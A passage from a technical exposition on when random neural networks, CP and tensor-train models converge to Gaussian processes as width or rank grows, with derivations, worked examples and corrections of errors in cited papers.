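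To test the theorem, Nait Saada and colleagues drew 10,000 random seven-layer tanh networks at each of the widths 3, 30 and 300. They used rank $n/2$ for the low-rank matrices and block size $n/5$ for the sparse ones, both rounded up. At width 30, the histograms of a fifth-layer unit agreed well with the predicted Gaussian. The joint distribution of two units approached independence somewhat more slowly with low-rank and sparse weights than with independent uniform ones. Weights from a Cauchy distribution, which violates the second condition, gave a poor match. They compared the distributions visually and did not test a rank that grows more slowly than the width.

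The paper extends its theorem to convolutional networks, but its formula for the covariance between two positions is wrong. It pairs weights that act on the same pixel, when it should pair weights at the same offset within the filter. For example, if the filters have width 1 and no biases, and the image has two equal pixels, the outputs at the two positions are identical, but the formula gives them zero covariance. The mistake does not affect a flattened network, which uses the formula only where the two positions are the same, but it would give the wrong kernel after pooling.

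### A narrow layer between wide ones

Some networks have a deliberately narrow hidden layer, called a bottleneck. An autoencoder, for example, compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. In *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020) hold the bottleneck at a fixed width $k$ and let all the other hidden layers grow. The part of the network before the bottleneck converges to a Gaussian process with $k$ outputs, and the part after it converges to another Gaussian process that takes these outputs as its inputs. The whole network converges to the composition of the two, which is generally not a Gaussian process.

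The proof must show that the limit of the composed networks is the composition of the two parts' limits. Agrawal and colleagues prove a form of convergence for the second part that is uniform over bounded sets of inputs. Convergence at each fixed input is not enough, because the second part's inputs are random and change as the first part grows.

For ReLU units with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, the earlier one-layer calculation gives the size of the departure from Gaussian behaviour. The bottleneck gives the output a random conditional variance, which the infinitely wide layers around it pass on unchanged. The output at a single input has excess kurtosis $15/k$, compared with $6/r$ for a Gaussian low-rank matrix, which is a bottleneck without an activation function. Two outputs at the same input are also dependent, to the same degree as in a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units.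 With ten bottleneck units, their squares have correlation 0.14.

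## Taking the limit of a sum of rank-one tensors

The weight matrix of a low-rank layer is a sum of outer products of two vectors. A canonical polyadic (CP) model extends this to a weight tensor, an array with any number of indices, by summing outer products of several vectors. Each product is a rank-one tensor with its own weights, so the terms are independent and the central-limit argument is as short as Neal's.

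### Product features and their weights

Suppose the input has $D$ variables. For each variable $x_d$, choose $M$ fixed functions, such as powers or sine waves, and collect their values in a feature vector $\Phi^{(d)}(x_d)$. Multiplying one feature from each vector gives $M^D$ product features, and a linear model in these features is

$$f(x) = \sum_{m_1=1}^M \cdots \sum_{m_D=1}^M W_{m_1\dots m_D}\; \Phi^{(1)}_{m_1}(x_1) \cdots \Phi^{(D)}_{m_D}(x_D).$$

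The weights form a tensor $W$ with $D$ indices, one for each variable. For two variables with the features $1$ and $x_d$, the product features are $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$. The number of weights grows exponentially with $D$. With ten features for each of eight variables, there are already 100 million weights.

The CP form, which Hitchcock introduced in 1927, replaces the full tensor by

$$W_{m_1\dots m_D} = \sum_{r=1}^R \prod_{d=1}^D A^{(d)}_{m_d r}.$$

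The matrix $A^{(d)}$, with $M$ rows and $R$ columns, is the $d$-th core, and $R$ is the rank. The cores contain $MDR$ parameters (8,000 in the example above at rank 100) instead of $M^D$. Every tensor has a CP form with at most $M^{D-1}$ terms, so the rank restricts the weights only if $R < M^{D-1}$.

Computing the output does not require the full tensor. Let $a^{(d)}_r$ be column $r$ of core $d$. Exchanging the sums gives

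$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^R \prod_{d=1}^D a^{(d)}_r \cdot \Phi^{(d)}(x_d),$$

which takes about $MDR$ operations, as Wesel (2025), in *Tensor-Based Kernel Methods*, shows. At rank 1, the two-variable example is a product of two lines, $(a + bx_1)(c + ex_2)$, and a higher rank adds more such products.

### The limit theorem and its proof

Wesel and Batselier (2024), in *Tensor Network-Constrained Kernel Machines as Gaussian Processes*, let the rank grow while $M$ and $D$ stay fixed. All the columns $a^{(d)}_r$ are independent, with mean zero and covariance matrix $R^{-1/D}\Lambda^{(d)}$. Apart from this scaling, the columns of one core share a distribution that does not depend on $R$. The theorem states that $f$ converges to a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel

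$$k(x,x') = \prod_{d=1}^D k^{(d)}(x_d,x'_d), \qquad k^{(d)}(x_d,x'_d) = \Phi^{(d)}(x_d)^\top \Lambda^{(d)}\, \Phi^{(d)}(x'_d).$$

This is a product kernel, with one kernel per factor.

The power $R^{-1/D}$ divides the scaling equally among the cores. Each term contains one factor from each core, so its variance is proportional to $(R^{-1/D})^D = 1/R$, and the variance of the sum of $R$ terms does not depend on the rank. With eight cores, going from rank 1 to rank 100 multiplies each weight's standard deviation by only 0.75. If every core had variance $1/R$ instead, like the output weights of a network, the output's variance would fall as $R^{1-D}$, to $10^{-14}$ of its rank-1 value in this example. With no scaling, it would grow in proportion to $R$.

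For the proof, write $a^{(d)}_r = R^{-1/(2D)}c^{(d)}_r$, where $c^{(d)}_r$ has covariance $\Lambda^{(d)}$. Then

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt R}\sum_{r=1}^R h_r(x), \qquad h_r(x) = \prod_{d=1}^D c^{(d)}_r \cdot \Phi^{(d)}(x_d).$$

The function $h_r$ uses column $r$ of each core and no other weights, so the $h_r$ are independent random functions with the same distribution. Independence between the cores turns the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. The mean is therefore zero, and the covariance of one term is

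$$E[h_r(x)h_r(x')] = \prod_{d=1}^D \Phi^{(d)}(x_d)^\top E\!\left[c^{(d)}_r c^{(d)\top}_r\right]\Phi^{(d)}(x'_d) = k(x,x').$$

Each term has finite variance, so the Cramér–Wold argument shows that the values of $f$ at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit, as it does for Neal's network. Only the rank $R$ grows, so there is no order of limits to choose. The covariance of $f$ equals $k$ at every rank, and only the shape of the distribution changes as $R$ increases.

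Wesel and Batselier attribute the factorisation of the covariance to the linearity of expectation, but it requires independence between the cores. Yu and Chu (2007), in *Gaussian Process Models for Link Analysis and Transfer Learning*, treat a case without this independence. They model undirected links in a network, where the value for nodes $i$ and $j$ must equal the value for $j$ and $i$, by using the same random function twice:

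$$f(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt R}\sum_{r=1}^R t_r(i)\,t_r(j).$$

If the $t_r$ are independent Gaussian processes with kernel $C$, each product has mean $C(i,j)$, so the mean of the sum is $\sqrt R\,C(i,j)$ and diverges wherever $C(i,j)$ is not zero. Subtracting this mean restores the Gaussian limit, but the kernel becomes

$$C(i,i')\,C(j,j') + C(i,j')\,C(j,i'),$$

which is no longer a single product.

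Different factors may use the same feature vector, though not the same core. In the version published in 2025, Wesel and Batselier let every factor depend on the whole input, and the proof is the same. For example, if the features of every factor are $1$ and all the input variables, and $\Lambda^{(d)} = I$, the limit has the polynomial kernel $(1 + x\cdot x')^D$.

### Comparison with a hidden layer

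Wesel and Batselier note that the rank corresponds exactly to the width of a network with one hidden layer. The two models differ in how they build each term.

| | One hidden layer | CP model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | width $H$ | rank $R$ |
| One term | $v_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x + a_j)$ | $\prod_d a^{(d)}_r\cdot\Phi^{(d)}(x_d)$ |
| Variance of the weights | $1/H$ for output weights | $R^{-1/D}$ in every core |
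| Limiting kernel | an expectation over one unit | a product of $D$ kernels |

The nonlinearity in a CP model comes from the fixed features and from multiplying the factors, whereas in a neural network it comes from the activation function. The CP model's output is linear in each core when the others are held fixed.

Because of this linearity, the CP kernel depends only on the covariance matrix of each core, so coin-flip weights in every core give the same limit as Gaussian weights with the same covariances. Neal's limit has this universality only in the output weights.

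The kernel is also easier to choose, because with suitable features and $\Lambda^{(d)}$, each $k^{(d)}$ can approximate a standard kernel in one variable. In their experiments, Wesel and Batselier use ten features per variable to approximate Gaussian kernels, whose product is also Gaussian.

### Finitely many degrees of freedom

The limiting process has a simpler description that involves no rank. Return to the full linear model with $M^D$ weights and give the weights a joint Gaussian distribution with

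$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{m_1\dots m_D}, W_{m'_1\dots m'_D}) = \prod_{d=1}^D \Lambda^{(d)}_{m_d m'_d}.$$

This model is exactly a Gaussian process with the product kernel $k$. Wesel and Batselier find it remarkable that infinitely many CP parameters lead to a process that finitely many weights can define. This happens because a CP model of any rank is a linear combination of the same $M^D$ product features. Raising the rank beyond $M^{D-1}$ adds no new functions and only changes how probable the existing ones are.

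In the two-variable example, every function has the form $a + bx_1 + cx_2 + ex_1x_2$, so four values can determine it completely. Whatever the rank,

$$f(2,2) = f(0,0) - 2f(1,0) - 2f(0,1) + 4f(1,1).$$

After four noise-free observations at these points, the limiting Gaussian process therefore predicts $f(2,2)$ with zero variance. A kernel with finitely many features is called degenerate. Williams's kernel for error-function units is not degenerate, so no finite set of observations fixes the whole function. A CP model can also have fewer than $M^D$ degrees of freedom if some product features coincide. For example, three factors with the same features $1$ and $x$ of a single variable give eight weights but only four distinct product features, $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$.

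Having finitely many features also makes convergence easier to prove. The output is linear in the weight tensor, so the theorem amounts to convergence of the tensor's $M^D$ random entries. If the features are continuous, the whole random function then converges on any compact set, with no need for the separate bound on steepness that Hanin requires for networks.

Raising the rank brings a CP model closer to the Gaussian limit, but it soon removes the savings in storage when the full tensor is small. With $M = 2$ features for each of $D = 2$ variables, a CP model of rank 1 has as many parameters as the full tensor. With ten features for each of eight variables, the CP model has as many only at rank 1.25 million. Predictions from the limiting process require neither the cores nor the full tensor, because each entry of the kernel matrix is a product of $D$ numbers.

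### Random matrices of growing rank

With two factors, the weight tensor is a matrix and the model is familiar from matrix completion, the task of predicting missing entries such as a user's rating of a film. *PAC-Bayesian Matrix Completion with a Spectral Scaled Student Prior* (2021) traces placing priors on two low-rank factors to Geweke (1996), and its first use in matrix completion to Lim and Teh (2007).

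Let the two inputs be a row number $i$ and a column number $j$, and use one-hot features, which are 1 in the position of the chosen row or column and 0 elsewhere. The output is then a single matrix entry. With independent standard Gaussian factors $U_{ir}$ and $V_{jr}$, it is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt R}\sum_{r=1}^R U_{ir}V_{jr}.$$

Distinct entries are uncorrelated at every rank, because they differ in their row or their column, and the corresponding factors are independent with mean zero. But two entries in the same row, $W_{ij}$ and $W_{ij'}$, share the factors $U_{i1},\dots,U_{iR}$. Given these, the two entries are independent Gaussians with the same variance

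$$s_i = \frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R U_{ir}^2,$$

which has mean 1 and variance $2/R$. The covariance of the squared entries is therefore $\mathrm{Var}(s_i) = 2/R$. The variance of each square is $3E[s_i^2] - 1 = 2 + 6/R$, so

$$\mathrm{Corr}(W_{ij}^2, W_{ij'}^2) = \frac{2/R}{2 + 6/R} = \frac{1}{R+3}.$$

The correlation is 0.25 at rank 1 and about 0.01 at rank 100. Two entries in the same column have the same correlation, and two entries that share neither a row nor a column are independent.

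Pairs of entries do not reveal all the dependence. At rank 1, three entries of a two-by-two block determine the fourth, since $W_{22} = W_{12}W_{21}/W_{11}$. At rank $R$, the corresponding pattern is

$$E[W_{11}W_{12}W_{21}W_{22}] = \frac1R .$$

If two users agree about one film, they are more likely to agree about another. Matrix factorisation relies on this kind of pattern to predict a missing rating, and the pattern also disappears as the rank grows.

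In the limit, the entries are independent standard Gaussians, so observed entries give no information about missing ones. The vector $\mathbf k_*$ in the Gaussian regression formulas is zero, and every missing entry keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, however many others have been observed.

This limit applies to a fixed set of entries, and a rank large enough for it to approximate a few entries well can be far too small for a whole matrix. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix at rank 100, the squares of two entries in a row are almost uncorrelated. Yet every 101 × 101 submatrix has determinant zero, which has probability zero for independent Gaussian entries. Factorisations with hundreds of terms can therefore still predict well. Zhu, Yu and Gong, in *Stochastic Relational Models for Large-scale Dyadic Data using MCMC*, tested a related model on 2.8 million ratings of 1,648 films by 74,424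 users. Raising the rank from 16 to 100 reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.098 to 1.091, and at rank 300 it was 1.090. Their model infers the covariances of the factors, so the limit with independent entries does not apply to it directly.

### Restoring dependence between entries

Independence in the limit follows from the identity covariances. Now let the factors have covariance $\Sigma_{ii'}$ between rows and $\Omega_{jj'}$ between columns. The product kernel gives

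$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{i'j'}) = \Sigma_{ii'}\,\Omega_{jj'}.$$

Yu, Chu and colleagues published this two-factor limit in *Stochastic Relational Models for Discriminative Link Prediction* in 2006, 18 years before the preprint on CP models. Their proof applies the central limit theorem to each entry separately and then computes the covariances. This does not prove that the entries are jointly Gaussian, but the Cramér–Wold argument above supplies the missing step.

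Suppose two users have correlation 0.8, two films have correlation 0.5, and all variances are 1. The first user rates the first film 1.5 above the average, and this rating has no noise. The limiting process then gives these predictions.

| Missing rating | Covariance with the observed one | Predicted mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second user, first film | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| First user, second film | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
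| Second user, second film | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.84 |

If $\Omega$ is the identity, the columns are independent and the observation affects only predictions for the first film. Yu and colleagues identify this case with an earlier model for learning several tasks at once, in which each column is a separate draw from the same Gaussian process. An observation in one column can then affect predictions for another only if the data are also used to estimate their common covariance $\Sigma$.

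The covariances can come from known attributes, such as a film's genre, or from the ratings themselves. Yu and colleagues estimated $\Sigma$ and $\Omega$ from the ratings alone, using 20 terms and 63,592 ratings by 1,000 users. The root-mean-square error was 1.200, averaged over ten random splits of the data, compared with 1.368 for max-margin matrix factorisation. They say that max-margin matrix factorisation gives the same solution as their approximation when the covariances are fixed at the identity and the loss functions match, so the improvement is probably due to the estimated covariances. The experiment used a finite rank, so it does not test the Gaussian limit.

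The same construction works with more than two factors. The infinite Tucker model, as *DinTucker* (2013) describes it, gives each row, column or other index its own latent vector and computes one kernel per factor from these vectors. Given the latent vectors, the tensor's entries follow a Gaussian process with a product kernel. But the vectors are random, so the entries are generally not Gaussian unless we condition on the vectors. The same is true of matrix models with random $\Sigma$ and $\Omega$.

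A Gaussian process with fixed covariances lacks the low-rank structure of a finite factorisation. According to *The trace norm constrained matrix-variate Gaussian process for multitask bipartite ranking* (2013), however, it has closed-form inference, whereas the finite-rank model's posterior is hard to characterise.

A prior can also keep some low-rank structure at infinite rank by giving the terms unequal variances. For example, suppose the rows and columns are again independent and the $r$-th term has variance $2^{-r}$, so the first term contributes half of the total variance. The Lindeberg condition fails, and the limit is not Gaussian. The shared variance $s_i$ now has variance $2\sum_r 4^{-r} = 2/3$, so the squares of two entries in the same row have correlation $1/6$, the same as in a model with three equal terms.

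## Letting several tensor-train ranks grow together

A tensor train (TT) arranges its cores in a chain, and the terms of its output share weights, whereas each term in a CP model has its own. A TT with $D$ cores has $D-1$ ranks, which can grow at different rates. The limit is the same Gaussian process as for the CP model, but the proof needs the methods developed for deep networks.

### A product of random matrices

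A TT model uses the same $M^D$ product features as a CP model and writes their weights as

$$W_{m_1\dots m_D} = \sum_{r_1=1}^{R_1}\cdots\sum_{r_{D-1}=1}^{R_{D-1}} A^{(1)}_{1 m_1 r_1}\,A^{(2)}_{r_1 m_2 r_2}\cdots A^{(D)}_{r_{D-1} m_D 1}.$$

Core $d$ has three indices. The middle one selects a feature of the variable $x_d$, and the outer two link the core to its neighbours. The ranks $R_1,\dots,R_{D-1}$ are the sizes of these linking indices, with $R_0 = R_D = 1$. Physicists call the full tensor a matrix product state and its ranks bond dimensions.

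Summing each core against its features leaves a matrix $Z^{(d)}(x_d)$ with $R_{d-1}$ rows and $R_d$ columns, and the output is the product

$$f(x) = Z^{(1)}(x_1)\,Z^{(2)}(x_2)\cdots Z^{(D)}(x_D).$$

The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is a number. With ten features for each of eight variables and all ranks equal to 10, the cores have 6,200 weights, compared with 100 million in the full tensor. With only two variables, a TT model is a CP model of rank $R_1$.

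Wesel and Batselier draw the $M$ weights at each position $(r,s)$ of core $d$ independently of all other positions, with mean zero and covariance $(R_{d-1}R_d)^{-1/2}\Lambda^{(d)}$. Each rank belongs to two neighbouring cores, so multiplying these factors along the chain gives $1/(R_1\cdots R_{D-1})$, which is one over the number of terms in the sum. *Linear-Scaling Tensor Train Sketching* (2026) has the same scale for equal ranks $R$, with variance $1/\sqrt R$ in the two end cores and $1/R$ in the others. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) instead gives every core entry variance 1 and multiplies the whole tensor by $R^{-(D-1)/2}$. The choice makes no difference to the random function, because the output is linear in each core and a constant can move from one core to another. It is simplest to collect all the constants in front:

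$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R_1\cdots R_{D-1}}}\; G^{(1)}(x_1)\cdots G^{(D)}(x_D),$$

where the entries of $G^{(d)}(x_d)$ have covariance $k^{(d)}(x_d,x_d') = \Phi^{(d)}(x_d)^\top\Lambda^{(d)}\Phi^{(d)}(x_d')$ between two inputs, whatever the ranks.

### Paths that share weights

Multiplying out the matrices gives one term for each choice of $r_1,\dots,r_{D-1}$. Such a choice is a path through the chain, and its term is the product of one entry from every matrix. For $D=3$ the terms are

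$$P_{rs} = u_r\,B_{rs}\,v_s,$$

where $u$ is the first matrix, $B$ the second and $v$ the third.

Any two different paths are uncorrelated because they use different entries in at least one core, and those entries are independent with mean zero. The same holds when the paths belong to different inputs, so only matching paths contribute to the covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. This covariance is therefore exactly $\prod_d k^{(d)}(x_d,x'_d)$ at every rank.

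But paths that share an entry are dependent. $P_{11}$ and $P_{12}$ both contain $u_1$, so a large $u_1$ makes both larger in absolute value. If all entries are standard Gaussians, the covariance of $P_{11}^2$ and $P_{12}^2$ is $E[u_1^4]-1 = 2$, and the variance of each square is $27-1 = 26$, which gives a correlation of $1/13$. This correlation is small, but it applies to many pairs. When both ranks are 10, each path shares an end entry with 18 of the 99 others.

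### A proof that treats the paths as independent

Guo and Draper (2021), in *Infinitely Wide Tensor Networks as Gaussian Process*, study a closed ring of cores, in which the last core links back to the first. The ring becomes a train when the rank of that link is 1. They state a theorem that the output converges to a Gaussian process as the number of cores grows, provided the cores are random and independent and at least one rank is 2 or more. They add in a note that, for a fixed number of cores, sending at least one rank to infinity is enough.

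The proof sums each core against its features, which gives matrices whose entries are independent and identically distributed. Because the entries have this property, the proof treats the products along different paths as independent and identically distributed too, and applies the central limit theorem to their sum. The products do have the same distribution when each core's entries do, but they are not independent, so the theorem cannot be applied this way.

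The fourth moment shows how much the error matters. Take $D=3$, Gaussian cores and an input at which all matrix entries have variance 1. In the expansion of $f(x)^4$, the middle entry $B_{rs}$ identifies the path, so a product of four paths has non-zero expectation only if the paths match in pairs. The fourth power of a path has expectation 27. A product of two squares has expectation 3 if the paths share an end entry and 1 if they share nothing. Counting the cases gives

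$$\frac{E[f^4]}{E[f^2]^2} = \frac{27 + 3\left[3(R_1-1)+3(R_2-1)+(R_1-1)(R_2-1)\right]}{R_1R_2} = 3\left(1+\frac{2}{R_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{2}{R_2}\right).$$

If the paths were independent, each with excess kurtosis 24, the output would have excess kurtosis $24/(R_1R_2)$.

| $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Paths | Excess kurtosis if paths were independent | Actual excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.24 | 1.32 |
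| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0024 | 6.00 |

The last three models have equally many paths, but very different distances from a Gaussian.

### One growing rank is not enough

The formula also contradicts the note about a single growing rank. If $R_1$ goes to infinity and $R_2$ stays fixed, the ratio tends to $3(1+2/R_2)$, whereas a Gaussian has ratio 3. At $R_2 = 1$, every path contains the same entry $v_1$, and the output tends to a product of two independent Gaussians. At $R_2 = 2$, the limit is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. One growing rank is enough for a train of two cores, which has only one rank.

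*Linear algebra at exponential scale via tensor network dimension reduction* (2026) explains the factor $1+2/R$ using random cuts. For a Gaussian tensor train with all ranks equal to $R$, one can cut the chain between each pair of neighbouring cores with probability $1/R$, give each piece an independent Gaussian tensor, and multiply the pieces together. By the paper's theorem, the resulting tensor has the same first four moments as the tensor train. Each cut turns one Gaussian factor of the output into two and so multiplies the fourth moment by 3. On average, each link therefore contributes a factor of $(1-1/R) + 3/R = 1+2/R$. If a link's rank stays fixed, its chance of being cut does not change as the other ranks grow.

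Guo and Draper make the same remark about a variant whose features come from a random layer of neurons. The problem is worse there because all paths also share the random features. For example, with two cores and one ReLU feature for each, at least one feature is zero with probability $3/4$ at a given non-zero input, which makes the output zero whatever the rank.

### Are the outputs perfectly correlated?

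Guo and Draper call the Gaussian process from a plain tensor train "trivial". They argue that the output is linear in the weights, so the outputs at any two inputs are multiples of each other, with correlation $1$ or $-1$. Observing one output would then determine the whole function.

Their own covariance formula contradicts this. For the features $x_d$ and $1-x_d$ with independent weights of equal variance, each variable contributes the factor

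$$2x_dx_d' - x_d - x_d' + 1 .$$

If one variable changes from 0 to 1 while the others stay the same, its factor is $0$, so the two outputs have correlation 0. If it changes only from 0 to 0.5, the correlation is 0.71. The outputs at the opposite corners $(0,\dots,0)$ and $(1,\dots,1)$ are independent as well as uncorrelated at every rank, because they share no weights.

The mistake is to assume that two linear functions of the same weights must be proportional. With these features, a function of one variable has the form $ax + b(1-x)$, which is a straight line, so two points are needed to determine it. The outputs are all proportional only if every variable has a single feature.

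Ten months later, in *Neural Tangent Kernel of Matrix Product States* (2021), Guo and Draper used the same features, up to a constant, for inputs made of zeros and ones. They found that outputs at different inputs become independent as the ranks grow, which agrees with the covariance formula but not with the earlier claim.

### Sending the ranks to infinity one at a time

Wesel and Batselier prove the sequential limit by following the partial products along the chain. Let $h^{(1)}(x) = G^{(1)}(x_1)$, and let each further core produce

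$$h^{(d+1)}_s(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R_d}}\sum_{r=1}^{R_d} h^{(d)}_r(x)\,G^{(d+1)}_{rs}(x_{d+1}),$$

so that $h^{(D)}(x)$ is the output. For $d=1$, the terms with different $r$ share no weights. As $R_1\to\infty$ with the other ranks fixed, the multivariate central limit theorem therefore applies to the values $h^{(2)}_s(x)$ for all $s$ and any finite set of inputs together. The limits are jointly Gaussian with kernel $k^{(1)}k^{(2)}$, and values with different $s$ have zero covariance, so they are independent. The terms of $h^{(3)}$ are now independent too, and the same argument applies as $R_2\to\infty$. Each step multiplies the kernel by one more factor.

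A small error in the published proof is the claim that the entries of $h^{(2)}$ are independent because each is the same function of the $R_1$ entries of $h^{(1)}$. Sharing those entries makes the entries of $h^{(2)}$ dependent at finite $R_1$, and they become independent only in the limit. The sequential argument still holds because it uses their independence only after $R_1$ has gone to infinity. It requires the cores to have mean zero and the stated covariances, but not to be Gaussian.

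Guo and Draper had already given a sequential theorem of this kind for the closed ring. They describe the model as a collection of linear networks, one for each choice of features, and concede that two of these networks may be correlated if they share weights. With mean-zero weights, the networks are uncorrelated at every rank but still dependent. The covariance in their theorem has an extra factor for each core, equal to the core's number of features, and this factor does not follow from their derivation.

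### Why the deep-network theorem covers one input at a time

Wesel and Batselier handle ranks that grow together by using a theorem of Matthews and colleagues on deep networks whose widths all grow simultaneously. They treat the tensor train as a network with the identity as its activation function, no biases and a constant input of 1. The matrices $Z^{(d)}(x_d)$ are the network's weights, and the ranks are its widths.

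With Gaussian cores, this works at a single input $x$, because the entries of each matrix are independent Gaussians with the right scale. The theorem then implies that $f(x)$ becomes Gaussian. A Gaussian process must also be jointly Gaussian at several inputs, and here the comparison fails. In an ordinary network, the input enters only at the first layer, and later layers apply the same weight matrices to every input, whereas in a tensor train the input enters at every core, so $x$ and $x'$ give different but correlated matrices $Z^{(d)}(x_d)$ and $Z^{(d)}(x'_d)$.

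The proof, which already appears in the Wesel and Batselier preprint, tries to account for this by setting the variance of the network's weights to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{R_{d-1}R_d}}\;\Phi^{(d)}(x_d)^\top\Lambda^{(d)}\,\Phi^{(d)}(x'_d).$$

This expression depends on a pair of inputs, whereas a weight in a network has one variance for all inputs. It can even be negative. For example, with the features $1$ and $x_d$ and $\Lambda^{(d)} = I$, it is proportional to $1+x_dx'_d$, which equals $-1$ at $x_d = 1$ and $x'_d=-2$. If the construction is taken literally, the network would also give both inputs the same output, because it receives the constant 1 for each.

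The comparison works for several inputs if they differ only in $x_1$, because the features of $x_1$ then act as the network's input and all later matrices are the same. For general inputs, one could stack the matrices for $x$ and $x'$ as two diagonal blocks of a larger matrix, but its entries would include zeros and correlated pairs, which the theorem does not allow. The paper's simulations do not address this case either, since they compare the output with a Gaussian at one input at a time.

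### A direct proof for Gaussian cores

The simultaneous limit can be proved by the conditioning argument used earlier for deep networks, with one extra factor at each step. Choose $m$ inputs and label them by $a$ and $b$. Write $f_a$ for the output at input $a$, $h^{(d)}_{a,r}$ for the partial products, and $k^{(d)}_{ab}$ for the $d$-th kernel at inputs $a$ and $b$. Define the averages

$$Q^{(d)}_{ab} = \frac{1}{R_d}\sum_{r=1}^{R_d} h^{(d)}_{a,r}\,h^{(d)}_{b,r}.$$

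**Conditional distribution.** Fix the first $d$ cores. The next partial products are linear in the Gaussian entries of core $d+1$, so they are jointly Gaussian at all $m$ inputs. Those with different $s$ are independent, because they use different columns of the core. Those with the same $s$ have covariance

$$k^{(d+1)}_{ab}\,Q^{(d)}_{ab}.$$

The factor $k^{(d+1)}_{ab}$ appears because the two inputs have different but correlated matrices. In an ordinary linear network, this factor would be the same constant for every pair of inputs.

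**Mean.** Since $Q^{(d+1)}_{ab}$ averages products of these variables, its expectation given the first $d$ cores is also $k^{(d+1)}_{ab}Q^{(d)}_{ab}$. The first average $Q^{(1)}_{ab}$ has mean $k^{(1)}_{ab}$. Given all cores but the last, the outputs are Gaussian with the random covariance matrix

$$S_{ab} = k^{(D)}_{ab}\,Q^{(D-1)}_{ab}, \qquad E[S_{ab}] = \prod_{d=1}^D k^{(d)}_{ab}.$$

The mean is exactly the product kernel.

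**Variance.** We still need to show that $S_{ab}$ stays close to its mean. We rescale the features so that $k^{(d)}_{aa}=1$ at each of the $m$ inputs, which only multiplies each output by a constant. If some $k^{(d)}_{aa}$ is zero, the output there is always zero and needs no proof. After rescaling, $|k^{(d)}_{ab}|\le 1$.

The product of two mean-zero Gaussians with variances $p$ and $q$ has variance at most $2pq$. Given the first $d$ cores, $Q^{(d+1)}_{ab}$ is an average of $R_{d+1}$ independent products of this kind, so its variance is at most

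$$\frac{2}{R_{d+1}}\,Q^{(d)}_{aa}\,Q^{(d)}_{bb}.$$

At a single input, each core multiplies the second moment of $Q_{aa}$ by $1+2/R_{d+1}$, which is at most 3. The expectation of $Q^{(d)}_{aa}Q^{(d)}_{bb}$ is therefore at most $3^d$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Adding the new sampling error to the error inherited from earlier cores gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\,Q^{(d+1)}_{ab} \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}\,Q^{(d)}_{ab} + \frac{2\cdot 3^d}{R_{d+1}},$$

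and summing along the chain, which starts with $\mathrm{Var}\,Q^{(1)}_{ab}\le 2/R_1$, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\,S_{ab} \;\le\; 2\cdot 3^{D-2}\sum_{d=1}^{D-1}\frac{1}{R_d}.$$

For a fixed number of cores, the right-hand side goes to zero as every rank goes to infinity, so the random matrix $S$ converges in probability to the constant matrix $K$ with entries $\prod_d k^{(d)}_{ab}$. As in the proof for deep networks, the outputs are therefore jointly Gaussian in the limit, with covariance matrix $K$.

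The bound doesn't restrict how fast the ranks grow relative to each other. The ranks can be equal, one can be the fifth power of another, or they can go to infinity one after another in any order. For three cores with both ranks equal to 100, the bound is 0.12, while the exact variance of $S_{aa}$ is 0.04.

Every rank has to grow for the output to become Gaussian. At a single input, each core up to the second-last multiplies the conditional variance by an independent factor, the average of the squares of $R_d$ standard Gaussians. This factor has mean 1 and variance $2/R_d$. If one rank stays fixed, the conditional variance stays random and the output remains a mixture of Gaussians with different variances.

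As with CP models, if the features are continuous, the whole function also converges on any compact set.

### Cores that are not Gaussian

With other weight distributions, the partial products are no longer exactly Gaussian given the earlier cores, but the bound on $\mathrm{Var}\,S_{ab}$ still holds with a larger constant if the core weights have finite fourth moments. A central limit theorem is then needed only at the last core. Given the earlier cores, any combination $\sum_a\alpha_af_a$ is a sum of $R_{D-1}$ independent terms with unequal variances, and the Lindeberg–Feller theorem applies if no small group of terms dominates. The fourth moments of the partial products stay bounded, so this condition holds with probability tending to 1.

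Finite variance is enough. To show this, we replace every core weight whose magnitude exceeds some level $T$ by zero, then subtract the mean. Since different paths are uncorrelated, the variance of the resulting change in the output has a bound that does not depend on the ranks and goes to zero as $T$ grows. The truncated weights have finite fourth moments, so the previous argument covers them. The limit is therefore universal in all the cores, as it is for the CP model.

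*Quantitative de Jong theorems in any dimension* (2016) offers another route for weights with finite fourth moments and also bounds the error. It treats sums whose terms each depend on several independent variables and have mean zero when any one of them is averaged out. The sum over paths in a tensor train has this property. Such a sum becomes Gaussian if its fourth cumulant and the largest influence of any single variable both go to zero. The second condition is of the Lindeberg–Feller type. In a tensor train, the paths through a given entry of the first core contribute a share $1/R_1$ of the variance, and those through a given entry of an inner core contribute $1/(R_{d-1}R_d)$.

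Testing a single input is not enough to establish a joint Gaussian limit, as an example with coin-flip weights shows. The example has three cores with random weights $\pm1$ and the features $x_d$ and $1-x_d$, and $R_1$ grows while $R_2=1$. At the corner $(0,0,0)$, the output is a nearly Gaussian sum multiplied by a random sign, so it becomes Gaussian even though $R_2$ is fixed. At $(0,0,1)$, the output is the same sum multiplied by a different random sign. In the limit, the two outputs form the pair $(Z, SZ)$, where $Z$ is Gaussian and $S$ is an independent random sign, and this pair is not jointly Gaussian. For random projections, *Rademacher Random Projections with Tensor Networks* (2021) proves that coin-flip cores satisfy the same variance bound as Gaussian ones, but a variance bound does not establish a Gaussian limit.

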